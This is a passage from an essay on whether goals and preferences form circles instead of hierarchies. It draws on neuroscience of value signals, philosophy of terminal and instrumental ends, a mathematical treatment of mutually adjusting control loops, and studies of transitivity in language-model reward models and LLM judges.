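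These neurons also respond to an option in the same way whatever the alternative is, which Padoa-Schioppa and Assad call menu invariance. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains this with a restaurant menu, where steak has the same value whether the alternative is salmon or lobster. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis writes that menu invariance "implies choice transitivity". If lobster always has a value of 3, steak 2 and salmon 1, the numbers form a scale of value, like fixed bids to a central switch. For preferences to be circular, salmon's value would have to change with the alternative, for example from 1 against steak to 4 against lobster.

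The implication holds only if the animal chooses by comparing these numbers, and there is evidence that it does. According to the Washington University laboratory, electrical stimulation experiments showed that the values in this region help cause the monkey's choices. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) argue in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* that the region also helps compare these values.

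Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, later tested the idea by recording neurons while monkeys chose between bundles of two juices. Two bundles lie on the same indifference curve if the monkey likes them equally, for example if it likes a lot of blackcurrant with a little mango as much as a little blackcurrant with a lot of mango. Some neurons responded equally to such bundles, and their activity predicted which bundle the monkey would choose. This is strong evidence that the brain can reduce two quantities to one number. Other neurons encoded the juices separately.

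The value an animal places on a reward changes as it consumes more of it. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) offered monkeys pairs of rewards that they tire of at different rates. *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* reports that the monkeys' choices shifted as they consumed more, and that the responses of orbitofrontal neurons shifted with them. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes earlier work in which neurons responded less to a smell after the animal had drunk its fill of the matching juice. These shifts aren't evidence for McCulloch's circular preferences, which arise under constant conditions.

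*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that rats choosing among several kinds of pellet on different days passed a stricter test of consistency. If a rat treats one banana pellet as equal to two grain pellets, and one grain pellet as equal to three sugar pellets, it should treat one banana pellet as equal to six sugar pellets. A consistent ranking alone doesn't require this, so the test could detect the hidden circular tendency that Singh and Davidov describe, in which an animal's choices fit a ranking but the strengths of its preferences are inconsistent with one another.

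In that same experiment, silencing the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex did not affect the rats' choices. This doesn't refute Padoa-Schioppa's theory, which concerns a more central part, but it means that finding value signals in a region isn't enough to show that the animal needs that region to choose.

The monkey and rat studies are good evidence for a common scale of value among foods and drinks. They are much weaker evidence for a scale that covers choices between food, a mate and escape from danger, which are the kind McCulloch had in mind. An animal might rank every drink consistently and still have circular preferences among activities, preferring drinking to eating, eating to sleeping and sleeping to drinking.

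### Choices spread over many regions

Neuroscientists including Paul Cisek, Laurence Hunt and Benjamin Hayden think that choice is spread over many parts of the brain instead of happening at one point of comparison. *A Biologically Plausible Computational Theory for Value Integration and Action Selection* (2015) uses a computer model to show how this might work. In the model, separate groups of neurons represent the possible movements, the value of what each would obtain, and the effort it would take. The movements compete while this information is still coming in. When two targets compete in this way, an animal often starts moving towards a point between them and commits to one later, which is hard to explain if it finishes choosing before it begins to move.

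Whether a choice spread over several regions uses a common scale of value depends more on how the regions combine their signals than on how many regions there are. Suppose one region responds to taste, another to effort and a third to danger. If each region gives every option a number and the animal picks the option with the highest total, the totals are a scale of value. But if any two regions can override the third, however weak their preferences are, the animal can choose in a circle, as McCulloch's three voters did.

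Some regions do represent value in a way that depends on the menu. *Transforming absolute value to categorical choice in primate superior colliculus* reports recordings from a midbrain area that directs eye movements in monkeys. Just after a monkey looked at an item, the response depended on which other items were available. Later in the same look, the researchers found no such dependence when they separated the responses by the monkey's choice as well as by value.

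Even the early responses would be compatible with a ranking. If neurons divide each option's value by the total value on offer, an option worth 2 gets 2/3 against an option worth 1, but 2/5 against an option worth 3. The signal changes with the menu, but the option with the higher original value always gets the larger signal. So although menu invariance guarantees transitive choices if the animal relies on those values, choices can also be transitive without it.

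### Is the cortex a heterarchy?

*The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) argues that the cortex is wired as a heterarchy. In the usual view, signals pass up through a series of regions, each recognising more complex things than the last. Anatomists can tell which region is higher because upward and downward connections end in different layers of the cortex.

This method would place each of the main areas for vision, hearing and touch above the others, because the direct connections between them resemble the usual downward ones in both directions. Hawkins and colleagues also point out that the second visual area receives some signals from the eye that do not pass through the first. As far as anyone knows, every cortical column, a small vertical unit of the cortex, also sends signals to areas involved in movement. If so, the highest regions are not the only ones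 that can influence movement.

They use "heterarchy" to mean a complex mixture of hierarchical and non-hierarchical connections. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), which describes software based on the theory, uses the word in much the same way. In this software, signals can skip levels, modules on different levels can vote, and every module can produce movement commands. The voting helps the modules agree on which object they are sensing, not on which goal to pursue.

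This comes closer to Bechtel and Bich's heterarchy than to McCulloch's, because many columns can act in parallel. It doesn't show that the columns have no common superior, since something outside the cortex could settle their conflicts. It also leaves open whether the animal has a common scale of value, because a brain that routes information in circles can still rank lobster above steak, steak above salmon, and lobster above salmon.

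### What would count as a circular dominance circuit?

To find circular dominance, experimenters would need three behaviours, each of which an animal performs reliably when circumstances call for it alone. In the same animals, with hunger and everything else held constant, A would have to prevail repeatedly over B, B over C, and C over A. This would establish the circular preference but not its cause. To show that a ring of inhibition causes it, the experimenters could find the connection through which each behaviour suppresses the next and silence these connections one at a time. Silencing the connection from C to A, for example, should stop C from prevailing over A and leave the other two contests unchanged.

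The grooming experiment would have shown circular dominance if activating the wing-cleaning neurons had left flies with dirty heads, while the head still took priority over the abdomen and the abdomen over the wings. None of the experiments described here found a circular dominance circuit between behaviours. The nearest candidate is still the balance organ of *Clione*, where directions of tilt compete instead of behaviours.

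Fruit flies would be good animals for testing whether circular preferences exist, because researchers can switch small groups of their neurons on and off. The test could use the three options that McCulloch gave his rats: food, a mate and escape from a shock. Hungry male flies choose food over avoiding a shock when they can smell the food. To complete a circle, equally hungry flies would have to choose avoiding a shock over mating, and mating over food. That circle would run in the opposite direction to McCulloch's.

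## Can loops that adjust each other be sorted into terminal and instrumental?

The ends in McCulloch's net override one another in a circle, but each is still terminal. Loops that set each other's references are harder to sort. In the household whose thermostat and fuel budget adjust each other, the family might keep either one for the sake of the other. Philosophers have long asked whether ends can support each other in this way.

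### Must every chain of ends stop?

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and desire would be "empty and vain". He identified the chief good with an end for which people desire everything else. The argument about infinity doesn't show that such an end exists, because different chains of purposes could stop at different ends. Someone might work to pay for music lessons and run to stay healthy, and want both music and health for their own sake.

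A modern version of the argument, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), starts with someone who says that it is good to help people in need. Asked why, they might answer that it is good for people's needs to be satisfied and, asked why again, that this gives people pleasure. Eventually they have to say that something just is good. If one thing gets its goodness from a second, and the second from a third, something must be good in itself.

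*Jamieson on Intrinsic Value*, a set of notes on the philosopher Dale Jamieson, applies the same argument to circles as well as infinite chains. If an agent has finitely many ends, a chain of them can go on forever only by forming a circle. *Intrinsic Value and the Argument from Regress* (2007) concludes from the argument only that people need the idea of intrinsic value to think about morality, not that anything has such value.

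In an example from *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, someone picks up their car keys to drive to the supermarket for chocolate, then hears that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. The news makes every step of the plan pointless at once.

Suppose Paul drives a taxi only to pay for petrol, and buys petrol only to drive the taxi. If he gave up both, he would lose nothing he cares about for its own sake. This seems to be the emptiness Aristotle had in mind, and a circle of aims produces it as well as an infinite chain does.

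### Ends that are also means

The American philosopher John Dewey rejected the idea that people first fix an end and then look for the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to bridge it is narrow at one end, she has poor balance, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the other side. By the time she has worked out how to reach the lake, she may no longer want to go, because judging the means has changed how much she values the end.

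The end also works as a means. Dewey (1964) points out that a person's idea of a house to be built differs from the finished house, and that the idea is a tool for directing the work.

Dewey didn't think this led to an infinite regress. He accepted that some values, such as the walker's fear of injury, have to stay fixed while a person deliberates. But she could question that fear on another occasion, perhaps because of what happened at the ditch. On this view, people always have something like a terminal end, but no end keeps that role permanently.

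That is a plausible account of how people change their minds, but it doesn't require a circle at any one time. The walker can have an ordinary chain of ends on Monday and a different one on Friday. Combining them might produce a circle, just as the academic who switched between rankings appeared to have circular preferences.

"For its own sake" can also mean two things. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 2012) separates the contrast between ends and means from the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic value. As Langton (2007) quotes Korsgaard, the first is about whether people value a thing for its own sake or for the sake of something else, and the second is about whether a thing has its value in itself or gets it from another source. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) lists several philosophers who conclude that a thing can be valuable as an end without being intrinsically valuable.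 For example, a man might treasure his grandmother's ring for its own sake, but only because it was hers.

Korsgaard's distinction matters for control loops because an arrow from one loop to another shows where a reference comes from, but not what it is for. That makes the arrow closer to her question about sources. A daughter can get her love of chess from her mother's enthusiasm without playing for her mother's sake.

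### Can a circle of ends hold itself up?

*Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz, 2008) gives the most developed defence of circular ends. Schmidtz imagines Kate, a teenager who wants to settle on a career but has no idea which. She chooses surgery in order to have a career, but in time she pursues it for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her original aim a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring another end.

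Schmidtz then builds a circle in three steps. In his first model, people choose final ends such as surgery in order to have something to live for, and nothing further justifies that aim. In the second, having something to live for serves survival by strengthening the will to survive. The third model gives every end a reason by adding that survival serves the final ends, since Kate has to be alive to operate.

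He calls this a "nonvicious circle" because each link is a factual claim that could be false. For instance, people with a vocation might not live longer than others. He also rejects Bernard Williams's view that at least one reason has to support itself. People may start with a bare instinct to survive, but he compares this instinct to a launching pad, which a rocket no longer needs once it has left.

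Kate's circle differs from Paul's because she would still want to operate if someone guaranteed her survival, whereas Paul would stop driving if he had free petrol for life. So Schmidtz leaves intact Aristotle's claim that people must pursue something for its own sake, but shows that such an end can still have a further justification. He also points out that an end can be both final and instrumental, as when someone runs for pleasure and for health. A circle of ends is empty unless some of them have value of their own, in addition to any they get from the next.

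### Ordering groups of loops

We can assume for now that one control loop sets another's reference only when the second serves the first, as a boiler serves a room thermostat. The two cars on the motorway break this rule, because the rear car doesn't slow down for the front car's benefit. If we draw an arrow from each loop to every loop whose reference it sets, and the arrows never form a circle, then the loops with no arrow pointing at them are terminal and the others are instrumental.

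If the arrows form circles, the loops have to be grouped before they can be sorted. Two loops belong to the same group if a path of arrows leads from each to the other. A loop that isn't part of any circle forms a group by itself. Arrows between groups can't form a circle, because then the loops in those groups could all reach one another and would be a single group. The groups therefore have an order even though the loops inside them don't, and a group is terminal if no arrow points at it from outside.

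Suppose the household also has a savings plan that sets the fuel budget, and a boiler whose reference comes from the thermostat. The savings plan is at the top, the boiler is at the bottom, and the budget and thermostat form a pair in the middle. If the family abandons the savings plan, the pair becomes the top. We can then say that the pair is terminal, but we can't say which of its two loops is terminal.

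A computer can find these groups in time proportional to the number of loops and arrows, but one extra arrow can change the results completely. If boiler repairs lead the family to lower its savings target, the boiler sets the savings plan's reference, and all four loops form a single group. In a densely connected nervous system, the only group might be the whole animal, and we would learn nothing about its goals by calling it terminal. To learn more, we would have to look at how the loops in a group affect each other.

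### Two loops with fixed parts

Consider two loops that each adjust the other's reference. Let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be the levels they maintain, and suppose each loop reaches its reference. Then

*y*₁ = *b*₁ + *k*₁₂*y*₂

*y*₂ = *b*₂ + *k*₂₁*y*₁.

Here *b*₁ is the part of loop 1's reference that loop 2 can't change, and *k*₁₂ is how much that reference rises for each unit of *y*₂. The other two constants are defined the same way for loop 2.

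Let *b*₁ = 10, *b*₂ = 20, *k*₁₂ = 0.5 and *k*₂₁ = 0.2. Substituting the second equation into the first gives *y*₁ = 10 + 0.5(20 + 0.2*y*₁) = 20 + 0.1*y*₁, so *y*₁ is about 22.2 and *y*₂ about 24.4. A brief push on either level fades, and the pair returns to the same place. But raising either fixed part moves both levels for good:

| Fixed parts | Level of loop 1 | Level of loop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *b*₁ = 10, *b*₂ = 20 | 22.2 | 24.4 |
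| *b*₁ = 11, *b*₂ = 20 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| *b*₁ = 10, *b*₂ = 21 | 22.8 | 25.6 |

The two fixed parts are the best candidates for terminal references. Neither loop changes them, and together with the strengths of the two connections, they determine where the pair settles. But neither loop settles at its fixed part. Loop 1 would stay at 10 if loop 2 were at zero, but it settles at 22.2 because loop 2 contributes the other 12.2.

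Each loop's reference therefore has a fixed part of its own and a part set by other loops, much as someone might run both for pleasure and for health. The distinction between terminal and instrumental applies to these parts rather than to whole loops. If dehydration and heat do shift each other's thresholds in the body, the fixed parts would be the thresholds of a person who is neither dehydrated nor hot.

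Someone who saw only the final levels could not work out the fixed parts, because many other values would give the same levels. An experimenter could find them by holding loop 2 at different levels. With loop 2 at 0, 10 and 20, loop 1 would settle at 10, 15 and 20. The slope of loop 1's level plotted against loop 2's gives *k*₁₂, and loop 1's level when loop 2 is at 0 gives *b*₁.

### Two loops with nothing fixed

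If both fixed parts are zero and the connections stay the same, then *y*₁ = 0.5 × 0.2 × *y*₁, which is true only if *y*₁ is zero. Suppose the levels stand for how much Paul values driving and petrol, with zero meaning not at all. Each value comes only from the other, so both shrink to zero, which is a simple case of Aristotle's argument.

But stronger connections give a different result. Let *k*₁₂ = 0.5 and *k*₂₁ = 2, with both fixed parts still zero. The first equation becomes *y*₁ = 0.5 *y*₂, and the second becomes *y*₂ = 2 *y*₁. These are the same condition, so the pair can rest at (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) or any other point with that ratio.

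Where it settles depends on where it starts. Suppose each level moves towards its reference at a rate proportional to the remaining gap, with the same lag τ for both:

τ d*y*₁/d*t* = 0.5*y*₂ − *y*₁

τ d*y*₂/d*t* = 2*y*₁ − *y*₂.

If we double the first equation and add the second, the right-hand sides cancel, so 2*y*₁ + *y*₂ never changes. A pair that starts at (3, 2) has a total of 8. The only resting point with that total is (2, 4), so the pair settles there. If someone then pushes *y*₁ up from 2 to 4, the total becomes 12, and the pair settles at (3, 6).

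This pair keeps a trace of its history even though its connections haven't changed. Dehghani describes the same kind of memory in McCulloch and Pitts's on/off nets, where a signal going round a loop can keep a record of an event after the event is over. The pair's starting point resembles Schmidtz's launching pad, because it determined where the pair ended up but no longer keeps it there.

Neither loop has a terminal reference, because neither would always return to a particular level. The pair does restore the two-to-one ratio after a disturbance, but that ratio is a property of the pair, not of either loop.

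Such a pair is a special case because the two strengths have to multiply to exactly 1. If the product is 0.99, both levels sink towards zero, halving about every 140 lags. If it is 1.01, they grow without limit. Few real circuits could be so exact, but one that came close could retain traces of its earlier levels for a long time.

### Does the slower loop rank higher?

One way to rank two loops within a group is by speed. In the first pair, with fixed parts of 10 and 20, suppose that loop 1 is very slow and starts at 10. Loop 2 quickly reaches 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 22. Loop 1 then rises slowly to 22.2, and loop 2 rises with it to 24.4. Over any short period, loop 1 seems to stay constant and set loop 2's reference, much as the slow planner in a three-layer robot guides the faster layers.

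In the long run, however, the pair settles at the same levels whichever loop is slower, and raising *b*₂ by 1 still raises loop 1 by about 0.56. The loops' speeds therefore affect which one leads for a while, but they can't be used to identify which one determines the outcome.

In the pair with no fixed parts, speed does affect the outcome. If loop 1 is nine times slower than loop 2, the total that stays constant is 18*y*₁ + *y*₂. Starting from (3, 2), the pair then settles at (2.8, 5.6) instead of (2, 4). The slower loop stays closer to where it started and so has more influence over the result, but that is no reason to call it terminal and the other loop instrumental.

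In some cases the slower loop is clearly the means. A doctor may revise the dose of a patient's tablets every few months to control her blood pressure. Ranking slower loops higher would wrongly put the dose above the blood pressure.

### Does the stronger influence rank higher?

We could also rank the loops by how strongly each influences the other. In the first pair, *k*₁₂ = 0.5 and *k*₂₁ = 0.2, so loop 2 seems to influence loop 1 more than the reverse and might rank higher. *How directed is a directed network?* (2020) extends this idea to networks of any size. It adapts the ecologist's "trophic level", which places plants below herbivores and herbivores below carnivores, to give every item in a network a level, even if the network contains circles. The levels rise by one along each arrow on average.

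A network's "incoherence" measures how badly its arrows fit these levels. For an arrow of strength *w* from an item at level *h* to one at level *h′*, the misfit is *w*(*h′* − *h* − 1)². According to *Directed Cycles as Higher-Order Units of Information Processing in Complex Networks* (2025), the incoherence is the sum of the misfits divided by the sum of the strengths. The incoherence is 0 if every arrow goes up exactly one level. *Strong Connectivity in Real Directed Networks* (2022) gives directed cycles as examples of networks with the maximum incoherence, 1.

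For two loops, the difference in level is the difference between the two strengths divided by their sum. In the first pair this is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and loop 2 is at the lower level because it is closer to the source of influence. The incoherence is 1 − 0.43², or about 0.82, so the pair is mostly circular, with a slight direction.

Unfortunately, these numbers depend on the units. Suppose we measure loop 1 in units ten times as large, as if switching from millimetres to centimetres. The circuit is the same, but the strengths change:

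| | Original units | Loop 1 in units ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of loop 2 on loop 1 (*k*₁₂) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Influence of loop 1 on loop 2 (*k*₂₁) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Loop with the stronger influence | Loop 2 | Loop 1 |
| Incoherence | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Product of the two influences | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The change of units reverses the ranking and makes a near-circle look like a near-hierarchy. Only the product stays the same, and it measures how strongly the circle feeds back on itself, not which loop comes first. The comparison makes sense if both loops measure the same kind of thing, such as two temperatures, but there is no obvious way to compare degrees with pounds.

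Even with suitable units, a strong influence isn't evidence of a purpose, as with the two cars on the motorway.

### A causal test for ends

Speed and strength describe how references change, but *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test that is closer to what an end is for. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

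Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left.

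The mouse therefore adapts to changes in how its choice affects its position. To test whether it values position for its own sake, the experimenter makes it equally likely to get the cheese wherever it goes. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it valued position only as a means to the cheese. The mouse does adapt to changes in where the cheese is, and nothing further in the model explains why, so the cheese counts as terminal.

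An outcome is terminal for a choice if the agent's rule for choosing still adapts to changes in how that outcome comes about, even after the experimenter has cut off all the outcome's further effects. This adaptation must also disappear if the choice no longer has any effects. This improves on the rough test of removing the further end and seeing whether the pursuit continues, because it checks whether the agent adapts.

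### What the test finds in a circle

Kenton and colleagues don't allow events in their models to cause one another in a circle, so the test can't be applied directly to two levels that affect each other. They do allow circles among the rules by which agents choose, and note that such a model may have no solution, one solution or several. But a circle of events can be spread out over time into a chain, which the test can handle. For example, this month's temperature affects next month's budget, which affects the temperature the month after.

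If the two loops follow fixed rules, like those in the equations, the test finds no terminal ends. Kenton and colleagues similarly argue that a thermostat by itself isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designer would have adapted, though, so they count the thermostat as an agent if the process that created it is included. The ends that the test then finds may be the designer's.

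The family with the thermostat and the fuel budget can adapt, so the test can address whether they save in order to keep warm or the reverse. Suppose they fix next month's budget in advance, so the temperature can no longer affect it. If they still change how they set the thermostat when the insulation gets worse, warmth is terminal for them. Then suppose spending no longer affects the thermostat. If they still change their spending habits when the price of gas rises, saving money is terminal too. The test could find that both ends are terminal, or only one.

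It could also find that neither is, as with Paul. In that case, the result depends on where the experimenter's model stops. If the model ends with June's budget, the test can't cut off that budget's effects on July. The family may still adapt to whatever affects June's budget, and the budget will then seem terminal only because it comes last. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge more generally that if a model leaves out what an agent really cares about, the outcomes that lead directly to it will look like the agent's ends. For example, if the model left out the cheese, the mouse would seem to value the right-hand square for its own sake.

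The method also fails in a case close to mutual adjustment. Suppose Ann's choice affects Ben's payoff and Ben's choice affects Ann's, but Ann can affect her own payoff only by changing how Ben decides. The test then fails to identify her choice as a choice or her payoff as an end, because it assumes that agents don't plan around each other's reactions in this way.

In another example from Kenton and colleagues, a human and a robot make separate decisions but share one payoff, and the method treats them as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues count this as an error. But treating two loops inside one animal as a single agent might be right if they really serve a shared end, because "terminal" would then apply to the two loops together.

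Diagrams alone can't replace such experiments. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from the agent's choice to its payoff. In an ordinary chain, this rules out side effects, such as the noise a car makes on the way to the supermarket. In a circle, a long enough path passes through every part of the circle, so the condition can't rule out any of them.

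### Does the circle depend on the description?

A more basic objection is that the circle may not be there at all. In the first pair of loops, let *u* = *y*₁ + 1.58*y*₂ and *v* = *y*₁ − 1.58*y*₂. After some rearranging, the two original equations become

*u* = 41.6 + 0.316*u*

*v* = −21.6 − 0.316*v*.

Neither equation contains the other's quantity. If the loops have equal lags, *u* moves to about 61 and *v* to about −16 without either affecting the other. The two loops that seemed to adjust each other are now separate, and each has its own fixed part.

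The same pair can look like a hierarchy. If we describe it using *u* and *y*₂, then *u* affects *y*₂ but nothing affects *u*, so *u* is at the top. If we use *v* and *y*₂ instead, *v* is at the top. This doesn't work for every circle. If the two influences had opposite signs and the lags were equal, the levels would spiral towards their resting point, and no combination like *u* or *v* would be independent of the rest.

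The size of a fixed part also depends on the choice of zero point. If we measure *y*₂ from 20 instead of 0, loop 1's equation becomes *y*₁ = 20 + 0.5(*y*₂ − 20), and its fixed part is 20 instead of 10. The pair still settles at the same levels, and raising a fixed part by 1 still has the same effect. It is therefore safer to say which part of a circuit holds a terminal reference than to say what number that reference is. Changing the zero point would also give fixed parts to the pair that had none, but that pair would still have no particular place to settle.

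The answer also depends on how detailed the model is. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning program with two parts, a critic that predicts the reward for each action and an actor that follows the critic's advice. In a detailed model, these are two agents with different ends. The actor adapts to the critic's scores but not directly to changes in how its actions affect the world. A coarser model that leaves out the critic has one agent, which tries to influence the world to get a reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate.

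One reply is to ask what someone can do to the system. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) defines the direction of cause and effect relative to a set of elementary actions. In its example of an urn of red and blue balls, it isn't clear whether the number of one colour affects the number of the other until someone specifies which actions are possible.

By this standard, the circle between loops 1 and 2 is real if each loop has its own sensor and its own dial. Nothing in the circuit senses *u* or *v*. To change *u* without changing *v*, someone would have to turn both dials together, raising *b*₁ by 1.58 for every 1 added to *b*₂. Unlike a heating engineer, a physiologist often can't see which dials there are. A drug or an electrode that always shifted both fixed parts in that proportion would make *u* look like a single loop with its own reference.

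## What follows for finding goals in trained neural networks?

A physiologist often can't tell which parts of an animal can be adjusted separately, but anyone with a copy of an artificial neural network can read and change every number in it, so these networks should be good places to look for goals. The most studied ones are language models, which developers train to predict text and then to give answers people like.

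Researchers who look for a model's goals often assume that one goal or measure of value stands above the rest. For example, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) fitted a single scale of value to each model's choices, and other researchers ask whether some models ultimately pursue reward. If a model's goals adjust one another in a circle, a search for the top goal will either fail or stop at an arbitrary point.

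### Where a network can contain a circle

Most language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer processes the output of the layer below for the current token and earlier ones. The last layer gives every possible next token a probability. During one run, called a forward pass, signals move only up the stack, so no part of the network can affect itself. This means no two parts can set each other's references.

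A loop becomes possible when the model generates text. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so the loop closes outside the network, like most of McCulloch's dromes. A late layer can now affect an early one, but in a standard transformer only through the chosen token, because the stored results from earlier tokens feed only into higher layers. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, but over thousands of tokens a model can write a plan, read it and revise it.

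A model that saves notes to a file has a similar loop that can last for weeks. Some networks also have recurrent layers, which carry their own activity from one step to the next. Two units in such a layer can affect each other without any text in between.

### One number for each answer

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

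Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted probability that someone prefers A is

P(A,B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

If one answer scores a point higher than another, the model gives a 73% probability that it will be preferred. Because each answer has a single score, the model can never predict circular preferences. A scale of value is therefore part of the design before anyone collects data.

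Suppose A beats B in two thirds of their comparisons, B beats C in two thirds of theirs, and C beats A in two thirds of theirs. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that three people who each have consistent preferences can together produce these win rates, as McCulloch's three voters did.

With 300 comparisons for each pair, A beats B 200 times and C 100 times, so it wins 300 of its 600 comparisons. B and C also win 300 of 600 each. Under the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, each answer's predicted number of wins always equals its actual number. Equal scores meet this condition because they predict a probability of one half for every pair. Any other scores would predict more than 300 wins for the highest-scoring answer. The reward model therefore gives all three answers the same score, and people who strongly disagree produce the same scores as people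 who don't care.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent the preferences of a majority exactly when they contain no cycle. This is the earlier theorem about scales of value, applied to votes. The paper also shows that with at least three voters, whose rankings are partly random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. But this result counts even a single cycle among thousands of answers, so a reward model could still match the majority on nearly every pair.

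Some developers deliberately remove circular preferences from the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats the Bradley–Terry formula as a smooth approximation to partly circular preferences. When comparisons form a circle that conflicts with a set of answers checked by people, the developers correct those comparisons or give them less weight.

None of this guarantees that the language model will have an internal scale of value. The reward model is a separate network, and Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing its scores with the language model's own values.

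### Training that allows circles

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replace the reward model with a preference model, which compares two answers and predicts which one people prefer. They then train the language model towards a Nash equilibrium, where no rival's answers would beat its own more than half the time. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time.

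In an example adapted from theirs, 32% of people prefer A to B, 34% prefer B to C, and 34% prefer C to A. Each person has only one of these preferences and tosses a coin for the other two pairs. B has a slightly higher Bradley–Terry score than the others, so a language model trained only to maximise reward always gives B, even though people choose A over B 66% of the time. The Nash solution gives A and B 34% of the time each and C 32%. In practice, developers also penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, which preserves some variety even with a reward model.

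Liu and colleagues show that the Nash solution is a mixture of answers only if no answer beats every other by a majority. If one answer does, the model always gives it, even if preferences among the others are circular.

Some ways of representing circles can't include such a winner. In the simplest version of the General Preference Model, each answer is a direction in a plane. The score of one answer against another is a constant times the sine of the angle between them, and the logistic function turns this score into a probability. If A, B and C point 120 degrees apart, each sine is 0.87. With a constant of 0.8, each score is 0.69 and each win rate is two thirds, so the model reproduces the circle exactly. But a fourth answer in the same plane can't beat all three, because its scores against them always add up to zero.

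Extra dimensions solve the problem for this circle. However, in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, the problem remains for some other circles. They solve this by adding an ordinary Bradley–Terry score to the circular part, much as Singh and Davidov divide the strength of a preference. This improved results by 1.23% with Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models recognise better answers. The method did particularly well on questions with several equally good answers. Ties aren't circles, so the improvement is weak evidence that the people who supplied the data had circular preferences.

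The Nash approach has also spread beyond text. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which generate images.

### Do language models choose in circles?

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. More capable models were less likely to have circular preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes. The rate was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports few circular preferences, with transitivity scores from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to a perfect 1.000 for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models.

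Random sets of three options are an easy test for a model to pass, though. Most models will rank a fall in global poverty, a kayak and an asteroid impact consistently. Tversky found circular preferences by making neighbouring options so similar that people ignored one of the differences, and a random draw from such a varied list will seldom produce options that close together.

Circles are more common when the options are similar. Developers often use one language model to judge which of two others gave a better answer. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's judgements of three models' answers to the same instruction were intransitive in 4.0% to 8.5% of cases, and most often when the three models were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was intransitive in 21% to 23% of cases, little better than chance. *LFQA-HP-1M*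 (2026), which tested judges on long answers, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

The circular preferences arise partly because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. Xu and colleagues reduced this bias by presenting each pair in both orders, but some circular preferences remained. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all the instructions, there were none among the 20 models it compared. The averages still didn't fit a Bradley–Terry scale perfectly, so the ranking depended on which model the others were compared with.

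### Averages that hide or create a ranking

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether averaging can create a ranking that isn't otherwise there. They asked five models to read short descriptions of two wrongs, each violating a different one of seven moral principles, and say which was worse. Every pair of principles appeared at six levels of severity and in both orders, which made 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models. They read the probabilities that each model gave to the answers "1" and "2" instead of asking each question repeatedly.

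In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking of the principles. One circular preference among a set's 35 triples was enough to fail this test, and random choices would pass it in about one set in 400. Only eight sets fitted a ranking in which every choice had a probability of at least 90%, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

Swapping the order of the options changed the ranking or the circular preferences in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, and it almost reversed one of Grok's rankings. This matters because position bias can look like a consistent set of values. If an experimenter always lists the principles in the same order, a model that always picks the first option will produce a perfectly consistent ranking, and swapping the options will reverse it.

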